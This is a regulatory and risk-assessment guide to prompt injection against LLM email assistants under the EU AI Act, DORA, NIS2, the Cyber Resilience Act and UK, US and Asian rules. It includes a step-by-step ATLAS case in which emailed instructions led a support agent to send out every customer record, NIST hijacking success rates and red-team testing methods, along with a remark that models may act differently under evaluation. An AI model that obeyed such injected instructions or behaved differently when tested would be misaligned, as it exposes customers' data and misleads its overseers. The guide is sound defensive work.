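The EU AI Act places different duties on the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Its main security rule applies to providers of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's security measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

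The article lists the AI-specific attacks that those measures must address where appropriate: tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Prompt injection is not on the list, but the general duty is wide enough to cover it. For example, a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is trying to alter the output of the recruiter's system. The applicant's permission to submit the CV does not extend to deciding how the system ranks it.

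Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe the level of cybersecurity against which it tested the system, so a deployer should receive some evidence of resilience. It is harder to say how much is enough, because neither article prescribes an injection test or a maximum attack success rate. A provider could report a low rate from a fixed list of old attacks, and the deployer would have to ask whether anyone had tried adaptive ones.

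### Why an ordinary office assistant may fall outside Article 15

*High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is that the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is that its intended use is sensitive. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

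An assistant that tells customers when their contracts renew serves none of the purposes listed in those areas, even though it can read every customer record and send email. A CV-ranking system is high-risk even with no tools, because the European Commission's *Employment* page gives job matching and ranking as an example. The classification depends on the harm that a system's decisions could do to people's health, safety or rights, so it is a poor guide to how much damage an injected instruction could do.

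Some office tools are borderline cases under the high-risk rules. In May 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that routine, low-impact workplace tools can fall outside the rules, but not if their outputs materially affect workers' rights or prospects. The Act also exempts some systems within the listed areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A tool that files CVs by date might qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their reliability or performance at work.

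A firm can also bring an ordinary assistant within the rules by changing its purpose. If the firm uses a general email assistant to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes it the provider of a high-risk system, subject to the duties in Article 15. The original vendor must then help, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. But the vendor need not help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A firm should therefore check the vendor's terms before using an assistant for a new purpose.

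Outside the high-risk category, the Act has little on security. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, and providers must generally ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but neither duty requires a defence against prompt injection.

### Duties of deployers

Article 26 applies to organisations that use high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. They must also suspend use if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights.

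The instructions for use might require the recruiter's staff to convert every CV to visible plain text before the model reads it. A recruiter that skipped this step would breach Article 26 even if no applicant exploited the gap. If the recruiter found that hidden instructions in a CV had changed a ranking, it would have to consider whether to tell the provider and the authorities.

The deployer must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This requirement covers the data's quality, not its safety. For example, a relevance check would not exclude a doctored CV, because the CV is still relevant to a hiring decision.

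### When the high-risk rules apply

Articles 15 and 26 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Summaries written before the change still give the original date of 2 August 2026.

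If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the underlying LLM counts as a significant change. There is a good argument that it should, because models differ greatly in how often they follow injected instructions.

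Even after December 2027, most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance. Outside bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems on that list. A provider will therefore be able to sell a CV-ranking tool that no independent body has tested for prompt injection. A national authority can still investigate afterwards. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is whichever is lower.

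### The draft cybersecurity standard

A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that the provider complies with the requirements it covers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis of Article 15, points out that this presumption gives providers an incentive to adopt harmonised standards.

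No harmonised standard yet covers the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and describes the rest as in development. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, in May 2026. Public comments closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

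Unlike the Act, CEN and CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) names indirect prompt injection, which it defines as embedding instructions in data that an AI system later processes, in order to influence its behaviour contrary to its intended use. Its other definitions help to connect injection to Article 15. An "adversarial example" is an input with a small alteration, such as noise added to an image, so the term fits hidden instructions poorly. "Model evasion" fits better because it covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. "Data poisoning" extends to data that the system retrieves while in use, so it could include a malicious document in a RAG store.

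The draft has a separate clause on threats to generative models. Its testing requirements cover when to repeat tests, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, and which results are acceptable. A requirement to state the attacker's assumed knowledge would be valuable because test results depend heavily on it.

In their draft standard, CEN and CENELEC accept that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft leaves the conventional security of the surrounding infrastructure to other standards. Providers will therefore need more than this draft, because some of the best protection against injection comes from ordinary limits on accounts and networks.

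The cybersecurity draft may be published with known gaps. To speed up their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed a draft approved at the comment stage to skip the final vote, with the committee addressing the comments in the next version. If the cybersecurity draft takes this route, an expert's objection to how it handles injection might not affect the first edition.

### Article 55 and the largest models

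Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

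The evaluations must include adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory text, calls for this testing particularly before the model first goes on the market, by internal or outside testers as appropriate. But the tests are for systemic risks, and the security duty largely concerns threats such as theft of the model. A provider could meet both requirements and still supply a model that sometimes follows instructions in a stranger's email.

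These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Providers may use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the code does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models.

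The firm with the email assistant has no duties under Article 55. It may benefit from Article 53, which generally requires providers of general-purpose models to explain their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build systems on them. A firm that builds its own assistant can use this information when deciding which tools to connect.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its main duties fall on manufacturers. Email programs with a built-in assistant and coding agents that people install on their laptops are both such products. A service that customers reach only through a browser usually is not, but the Act covers remote processing that the manufacturer supplies and the product needs for one of its functions, such as a cloud model that drafts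 replies for an installed email program. A firm that builds an assistant only for its own use does not put a product on the market, so it has no duties under the Act.

Manufacturers must assess the security risks, limit the routes an attacker could use, protect data, reduce the effects of incidents and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act does not mention prompt injection, but its recitals mention data poisoning and adversarial attacks as weaknesses that manufacturers of high-risk AI systems should consider.

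The Act prohibits manufacturers from supplying products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and it is well known that LLMs can follow injected instructions. Read strictly, this requirement could prohibit every email program with an LLM assistant. However, the Act defines a vulnerability as "exploitable" only if an adversary could use it effectively in practice. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its product complies if software outside the model prevents an injected instruction from doing serious harm. The argument would be weaker if the product's only protection were a filter.

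Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties started on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty covers products already on the market. EchoLeak would not have triggered it, because nobody knew of any exploitation. Microsoft would, however, have had to report real attacks on any part of Copilot that the Act covers.

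Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the manufacturer's formal declaration of conformity covers them. The declaration must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the manufacturer must still address AI-specific attacks.

### NIS2 and DORA

NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, public administration and digital services. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so the exact duties depend on the country. Many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing their laws.

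Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive requires organisations to manage risks to their network and information systems. The minimum measures include access control, incident handling, staff training and supply-chain security. NIS2 does not mention prompt injection, but an assistant connected to a hospital's mailbox is part of the hospital's systems. The hospital would therefore have to include the assistant in its risk assessment and consider the AI supplier's weaknesses. Management must approve and oversee the measures, so the IT department cannot decide on its own to let an agent read patients' emails.

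Organisations must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause serious disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. A leak of 14 ordinary customer records might not qualify, but the organisation could still have to report it under the GDPR.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies in the EU, in place of the corresponding parts of NIS2. DORA is technology-neutral and does not mention prompt injection, but its binding rules are the most detailed of any EU law that covers an ordinary email assistant today.

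If an insurer buys the assistant from a vendor, it must include the assistant in its inventory of systems and assess the risk before any major change. It must also list the vendor in a register of technology suppliers, and the contract must describe the service, protect data and require the vendor to help with incidents. If the assistant supports a critical or important function, such as handling claims, the insurer must also secure rights to inspect the vendor, plan how it would end the contract, and test the system at least once a year.

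DORA does not require those tests to include emails with injected instructions, but leaving them out would be hard to defend because the mailbox is the assistant's most exposed input. Larger institutions selected by their supervisor must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years. Testers imitate real attackers on live systems, which could show whether an email can reach payment or claims systems through an agent.

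The insurer must report major incidents within four hours of classifying them as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of them. To classify an incident, the insurer needs to know, among other things, how many clients the incident affected and what data they lost. This is difficult to determine if the assistant's logs do not link each email to the records the assistant opened when processing it.

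### The UK code and the ETSI standards

The UK has no general AI statute like the EU's. The government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, lists indirect prompt injection in its introduction as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The code's 13 principles set out measures that apply to many kinds of attack.

Several provisions bear directly on outside data. An organisation that adopts the code has to:

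- give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess the risk of each;
- check and sanitise data and inputs;
- design the system to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs;
- assess the security of components it obtains from others;
- manage the risk from functions that the model offers but the system does not need;
- test before release, and log what the system and its users do.

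The rule on permissions is the most useful for the email assistant because it supports limiting each lookup to the sender's own record. The sanitising provision is harder to apply. A program can remove hidden text and unusual links from an email, but no program can reliably remove every instruction and leave the customer's request intact. A firm that relied on this provision alone could follow its wording and still be easy to attack.

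The standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It then developed the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, with the same 13 principles. The standard lists indirect prompt injection among the problems that ordinary software does not have. It covers a wider range of AI systems than the high-risk category and, unlike the CEN and CENELEC draft, includes conventional measures such as access control.

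EN 304 223 is voluntary and does not give a provider the AI Act's presumption of conformity, which applies only to standards cited in the Official Journal. A British buyer could still require it in a contract and check the provider against its numbered provisions.

The binding rules for the email assistant in the UK are mainly data protection law and, for some firms, the rules of their sector. The NCSC is an advisory body, so its article on prompt injection sets no legal deadline for British companies.

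### NIST's work on AI controls and agents

US federal agencies must use parts of NIST's security catalogue, but private companies generally don't have to unless a contract or regulator requires it. Several NIST documents mention prompt injection. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to NIST's framework for managing AI risk, describes the direct and indirect forms and recommends testing for both.

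In August 2025 NIST proposed a more practical project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. An overlay selects controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to one kind of system. The proposed series includes overlays for an organisation that uses a generative AI assistant, for a single agent, and for several agents working together.

The catalogue already contains controls that suit the email assistant, including least privilege, event logging and information flow enforcement, which controls where data may travel within and between systems. CaMeL applies a similar idea when it checks whether a value from one source may go into a particular tool call. An overlay can show an organisation how to apply such a control to an agent, but it can't make the model trustworthy.

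In January 2025, NIST's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute used AgentDojo to attack an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute and its British counterparts developed new attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

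The model is old, so those rates are weak evidence about current systems. An organisation that wants to claim it followed NIST's advice should still test this way, by updating its attacks, repeating them and reporting results for each type of harm. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public for evidence on securing agents and gave indirect prompt injection as an example of a threat.

### American financial rules

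FINRA's page on prompt injection describes the attack in detail but creates no duty, because FINRA can generally make rules only through a process that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. The binding provision is Rule 3110, which requires a brokerage firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules.

The rule covers the supervision of people, not AI agents, so a firm needs employees who are responsible for what the agent does and written procedures for checking it. If a broker's AI assistant answers customers by email, its replies are business correspondence, and the firm has to supervise and keep them as it would an employee's. The firm remains responsible even if it buys the assistant from a vendor.

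In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents might act beyond the user's intended authority and that their many steps can be hard to audit. It suggested that firms consider monitoring an agent's access to systems, tracking its actions, deciding which ones need human approval, and restricting what it can do. These are suggestions, and a small firm could meet Rule 3110 with simpler measures if its agent had little power. But if instructions injected through an email caused the agent to send out account details, that would still raise the question of why nobody had restricted or monitored it.

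Brokers must also follow the SEC's Regulation S-P on customer information. The amended rule requires a written incident response programme and, in most cases, notice to affected customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to sensitive information. It applies whatever method the intruder used. Larger firms have had to comply with the amendments since 3 December 2025.

New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) supervises banks, insurers and other companies it licenses. Its cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, requires them to limit users' access to what they need, test their systems, and assess risks at least once a year and after material changes in technology. Connecting an AI agent to customers' records would often be a material change. Firms must also notify the department of certain incidents within 72 hours.

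In October 2024 NYDFS issued a letter explaining how Part 500 applies to AI risks. The letter imposes no new requirements and concentrates on deepfakes, AI-assisted hacking, data theft and dependence on vendors. It does not discuss hidden instructions as a separate threat, but it does say that companies using AI products should consider monitoring for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract private information. In an indirect attack the user's question may be innocent, so this monitoring has to include the agent's own database queries.

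### Singapore and Hong Kong

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issues guidelines as well as binding notices. Breaching a guideline is not itself an offence, but how well an institution follows the guidelines can affect MAS's assessment of it. The notices on technology risk and cyber hygiene cover matters such as incident reporting, administrator accounts and security updates, but do not mention prompt injection.

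In July 2024 MAS published a paper on the cyber risks of generative AI, including leaks of data and manipulation of a model or its output. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Under the proposal, institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much harm each could do, and apply controls in proportion. That approach suits prompt injection well if the assessment considers what an agent can access as well as how accurate its answers are.

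Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular on generative AI language models in November 2024. It covers licensed firms that offer services based on such models, whether they built the model or bought it. The SFC expects these firms to manage cybersecurity risks and, where practicable, to test the models periodically against adversarial attacks. It treats investment advice and research for clients as high-risk and expects a person to check such output before it reaches the client. The circular sets out expectations under existing conduct rules, so a firm that ignored the circular could struggle to show it was fit to keep its licence.

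### The instruments compared

The table describes each instrument as of December 2026. "Adopters" are organisations that choose to follow a document or accept it in a contract.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main demand | Does it name prompt injection? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's behaviour | No; it lists inputs designed to cause mistakes | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
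| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor and keep logs | No | Same dates as Article 15 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing; protection of the model | No | In application since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Nobody | Methods for meeting Article 15 | Yes | Draft; not harmonised |
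| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of connected products | Secure design, updates and reporting | No | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most duties from 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Risk management and incident reporting | No | Binding through national law |
| DORA | Most EU financial companies | Risk management, testing, supplier contracts and reporting | No | Binding since 17 January 2025 |
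| UK AI security code | Adopters | Limited permissions, input checks, testing and logs | Yes, as a risk | Voluntary |
| ETSI TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 | Adopters | Largely the same as the UK code | Yes, as a risk | Published; voluntary |
| NIST guidance and overlays | Adopters; some underlying controls bind federal agencies | Risk management, controls and testing | Yes | Guidance; overlays under development since 2025 |
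| FINRA Rule 3110 | US brokerage firms | Reasonable supervision | No; FINRA's explanatory page does | Binding |
| NYDFS Part 500 | Companies licensed by NYDFS | Access limits, risk assessment, testing and reporting | No | Binding |
| MAS notices | Financial institutions in Singapore | Technology risk controls and reporting | No | Binding; AI guidelines proposed in 2025 |
| SFC circular | Licensed firms in Hong Kong | Model oversight and adversarial testing | It refers to adversarial attacks | Supervisory expectations since November 2024 |

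A rule can apply to prompt injection without mentioning it. DORA, for example, covers every technology risk to an insurer's systems. The UK code names prompt injection but binds only organisations that have adopted it. An insurer in Paris can therefore have detailed legal duties when it uses an email assistant, while a small furniture shop in Leeds using the same assistant may have almost none apart from data protection law.

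Several rules can apply to the same attack. If an injected email made the Paris insurer's assistant leak thousands of claims, the insurer might have to send its first DORA report within four hours of classifying the incident and notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours. The assistant's vendor might separately have to warn the authorities within 24 hours if the assistant was a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and attackers had exploited a vulnerability in it. The insurer would need the vendor's help to establish what happened, so their contract should specify how quickly the vendor must supply its logs.

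## How should an organisation assess and document the risk?

Most of the rules in the previous two sections leave an organisation to choose its own security measures and justify the choice. A written risk assessment can provide much of that justification. The example below assesses the original email assistant, which reads a customer-service mailbox, looks up customer records and sends messages with no employee involved. The imaginary firm using it has 20,000 customers and expects about 1,000 hostile emails a year. If the firm also needs a DPIA, it can include the security assessment there, as the ICO suggests.

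### What the assistant reads and where it can send data

The firm starts by listing everything that can enter the context window and who can write it.

| Content source | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| New emails and attachments | Anyone |
| Older messages in the mailbox | Anyone who has ever written to the firm |
| Customer records | Employees, and customers who fill in their own details on the firm's website |
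| Delivery-failure notices | Whoever runs the recipient's mail server |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The firm's developers and any outside tool supplier |

Customer records can contain untrusted content, such as an instruction that a customer typed into a "delivery notes" box. A firm can easily overlook this because the records are in its own database.

The records contain names, addresses, contract dates and invoices. The mailbox contains years of correspondence and may also contain password-reset links, if an employee ever used the address to register with an online service.

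Data can leave in the text, attachments and recipient fields of an outgoing email. It can also leave through an image or link that loads when an employee views a message the assistant wrote. If an outside company hosts the model, every email the assistant reads goes to that company.

### The worst outcome for each tool

The firm now assumes that the model does whatever the attacker asks. David C recommends this assumption for any system that acts on an LLM's output.

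| Tool | Worst outcome | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | The assistant opens all past correspondence and marks complaints as read, so nobody answers them | Partly |
| Look up records | The assistant loads all 20,000 records, a batch at a time | Yes, if nothing leaves |
| Send messages | Customers get a request from the firm's real address to pay their invoices into the attacker's account | No |
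| Look up records and send messages | The attacker receives every customer's record | No |

The combination needs its own row because looking up records does little harm until the assistant can also send them somewhere.

A tool that changes data can give an attacker another way to steal it. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* includes updating customer records, as well as sending email, among its examples of stealing data through an agent's tools. If the firm later let the assistant edit records, an attacker with a customer account could make it copy other people's details into his own profile, where he could read them on the website. The same permission would also let an attacker delete or overwrite records.

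The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Because the firm has already assumed that the model will follow an attacker's instructions, the likelihood depends only on whether someone sends them, and someone probably will if the firm's email address is public.

### Checking the list against OWASP and ATLAS

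The firm checks its assessment against two public catalogues, because an assessor can easily miss a kind of attack that others have already described.

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten most critical risks to LLM applications. The latest edition (OWASP, 2026) gives attack scenarios and mitigations for each. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, then the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. The other seven risks are a compromised supply chain, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the search systems that RAG uses, and careless handling of the model's output.

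The firm can write a sentence on how each risk applies to the assistant. "Unbounded consumption" means an attacker can run up costs or overload the system, for instance by sending thousands of emails that each trigger a reply. The firm had not considered this, so it adds a daily limit on replies to each customer.

"Excessive agency" means that an LLM can do damage because it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The firm can check each tool for all three. The sending tool can add attachments, which it does not need to do to send a renewal date. The lookup tool has permission to open every record. Both tools act without an employee's approval.

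OWASP's ranking is a poor guide to how often attacks happen. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had counted only recorded incidents. OWASP says security teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean examples reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few criminals were attempting them. An organisation should use the list to find gaps in its risk assessment, and should estimate likelihood separately.

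MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues attacks on AI systems in *ATLAS* (2026). *ATLAS* grades techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised, and grades indirect prompt injection as demonstrated. It also breaks past cases into steps, and one case closely matches the email assistant.

In that case, researchers looked for support email addresses on a target's website. They sent an email telling any AI agent reading the mailbox to reply to an address they chose. They inferred from the reply that an agent was present, that incoming email triggered it, and that it could send messages. They used further emails to discover a file of account owners and a tool for retrieving records from Salesforce, a customer database. They then had the agent retrieve the whole file and every customer record, and email them the results.

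The firm can record what would stop or reveal each of these steps. It has nothing for the first step, because it would get no alert if the assistant replied to an unfamiliar address. Such an alert could have exposed the researchers before they took any data.

The catalogues are less useful for choosing defences. MITRE's companion catalogue, D3FEND, is meant to connect attacks to defences, but it does not yet do so for exfiltration through agent tools or for MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warned in May 2026 that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list concentrate on flaws in LLMs and may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP's 2026 edition, published in August, links its risks to a separate list for agents, which should narrow the gap.

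### Removing functions, or the LLM

The firm decides that it could not tolerate even one theft of all its customer records. A filter would make such a theft less likely, but removing a function can make it impossible. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction between tools that only summarise text, where an injection can bias the output, and agents, where it can trigger an action.

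The firm therefore chooses the redesigned assistant described earlier, in which the model only labels each new email. The model no longer searches records, chooses recipients, writes replies, or reads attachments and older messages. Fixing the recipients alone would not be enough, because an attacker who forged a customer's address could have the assistant send that customer a fraudulent message from the firm. The firm decides against a classifier, because an injection can now do so little harm that false alarms would probably do more.

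Some tasks should not involve an LLM. If the firm's assistant changed customers' bank details on request, the model would have to act on an outsider's text, and one mistake could send a refund to a thief. A web form behind a login would be a better way to make these changes.

A firm may also be able to avoid the work altogether. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including reducing or dropping low-value processes. If most enquiries are about renewal dates, the firm could print the renewal date on every invoice. It should also compare the LLM with a simple program that sorts emails by keyword. If the program does nearly as well, the LLM adds risk for little benefit.

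### What to test

The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for the UK government, recommends writing a test case for each control to check whether it works. The organisation needs three kinds of test.

The first test replaces the model with a program that imitates a fully hijacked model. The program returns labels that are not on the list, inserts other customers' names and tries to add recipients. The surrounding software should reject everything except a valid label. Any failure is a bug to fix, so covering every rule and unusual case matters more than the success rate. In the imaginary firm's first run, two customers shared an email address and the software opened the wrong customer's record. The firm now forwards emails from shared addresses to an employee.

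Next, testers send hostile emails to the real model. They should use the same model version, system prompt, mail software and permissions as the live assistant. Pasting an attack into the model supplier's chat window would not show how the firm's mail software handles hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that small changes in wording can alter test results, and that models may behave differently during evaluation. Testers should therefore vary the wording and mix the attacks with ordinary emails.

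At least one tester should know the defences and keep revising the attacks. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers developed attacks on one set of office tasks and then tried them on new ones, which shows whether an attack works beyond the cases used to develop it. The same attacks worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems, so keeping the assistant's design secret may not protect the firm much.

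Testers can start with published attacks that have beaten resistant models instead of inventing every attack themselves. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against each of 13 models. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

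The firm should try each attack several times, because the same email can fail once and succeed the next time. It should also report results separately for each outcome. NIST's average success rate of 57% covered five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average did not show that running the program, one of the most dangerous outcomes, was also likely.

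The last kind of test uses ordinary emails, because an assistant that refused every request would otherwise look perfectly secure. The firm replays 500 past enquiries and counts how many get the right answer, how many get a wrong answer and how many go to an employee.

Automating the tests makes them easier to repeat. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes scripts that imitate attacks, including prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE plans to publish the code.

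### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the testers send 300 different hostile emails and none succeeds. If each has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but it cannot say that the rate is zero. At 1%, about 10 of the 1,000 hostile emails it expects in a year would succeed.

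A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of tests.

| Tests, with no successes | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) | Successes in 1,000 hostile emails at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

If one of the 300 attacks had succeeded, the upper limit would have been about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the testers wrote only 30 emails and sent each one ten times. If the wording alone decides whether an attack works, the repeats add no information, and the firm has 30 tests with an upper limit of 9.5%. If chance matters too, the limit is between 1% and 9.5%. Repeated attempts show what a persistent attacker can do with one email, but the firm still needs to test a variety of emails.

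The tests also have to resemble real attacks. Blocking 300 old attacks copied from the internet is almost no evidence that the assistant would withstand an attacker who studies it. No formula corrects for that, so the firm should report the adaptive tester's results separately, with the time spent and what the tester knew. In this example, the tester knew the full list of labels and in two days found four emails that made the assistant choose a wrong label.

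Whether a 1% attack success rate is acceptable depends on the worst a successful attack can do. Ten successful attacks a year on the original assistant could mean ten thefts of the customer database, while ten on the redesigned one mean that ten customers receive an irrelevant but accurate fact about their own contracts.

### Who accepts what is left

The residual risk is what could still happen with the controls in place. For the redesigned assistant, the firm records three main residual risks. An attacker can make the assistant give wrong answers. Someone with access to a customer's mailbox can learn what that customer could have asked for. If a customer's registered address is out of date, a reply may go to a stranger.

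The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend defining in policy who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. The owner decides whether the risk is worth taking, and should be a manager who is responsible for the customer data and can switch the assistant off. A developer who wants to launch the assistant on time is a poor choice, and a vendor cannot accept the risk on the firm's behalf. Sotiropoulos adds that whoever is responsible for the data should review the intended use and the controls.

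David C stresses that risk owners must know that no product removes prompt injection completely. They also need to understand that signing to accept the risk does not release the firm from its legal duties to customers.

### Assessing a product the firm buys

If the firm buys the assistant, it should make the same lists of sources, tools and outcomes. It will need the vendor's help to complete them.

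| Subject | What to ask the vendor | What the contract should secure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What does the product read by default, and can the customer switch off each source? | Notice before the vendor adds a source |
| Actions | Which tools can it use, and which outside addresses can it contact? | New tools stay off until the customer enables them |
| Testing | Who tested which configuration, with what attacks and how many attempts? | Current results, and permission for the customer to run its own tests |
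| Model | Which model does it use, and how often does that change? | Advance notice, and a right to delay or suspend use |
| Logs | Can the customer export the model's full input and its tool calls? | A retention period, and a deadline for supplying logs after an incident |
| Flaws | How quickly has the vendor fixed earlier ones? | Prompt notice of flaws and breaches, and help investigating them |

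Using the latest model is a weak answer to the question about testing, because more capable models were not consistently safer in the competition that NIST describes. Sotiropoulos suggests consulting a model's published documentation and benchmarks, or running one's own benchmarks.

A large vendor may refuse to negotiate any of this. The firm can still choose a product with better settings, connect fewer sources or decide not to buy.

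Even with a good contract, a customer usually cannot verify how the vendor trained the model, how its filters work, or whether the model now in use is the one the vendor tested. For example, a customer who expected Copilot's injection classifier to stop an attack like EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral describe, would have been wrong and would have had no practical way to find out beforehand.

In the table of worst outcomes, the firm should therefore not count protections it can't check. It should rely on limits it sets and can test itself, such as which mailboxes the product may open. It can also create a few fictitious customers with distinctive details and try to get the product to reveal them. An alert on those details would later help detect a real leak.

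### When to repeat the assessment

In the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical case of the hijacked procurement agent, the organisation checked the agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents later came to rely on it, so even a sound initial check would have gone out of date.

The firm should reassess when any of these changes:

- the model, including an update by the supplier;
- the system prompt or the surrounding software;
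- a tool, or the permissions of an existing one;
- a data source, or the people who can write to it;
- the data in the customer records, for example if the firm starts storing bank details;
- the amount of human approval.

An incident, a near miss or a newly published attack on a similar system should also prompt a review. If the organisation changes the model, it should repeat the tests with hostile and ordinary emails. Before testing a new tool or data source, it should first revisit the list of worst outcomes, since the old tests may not cover the new danger.

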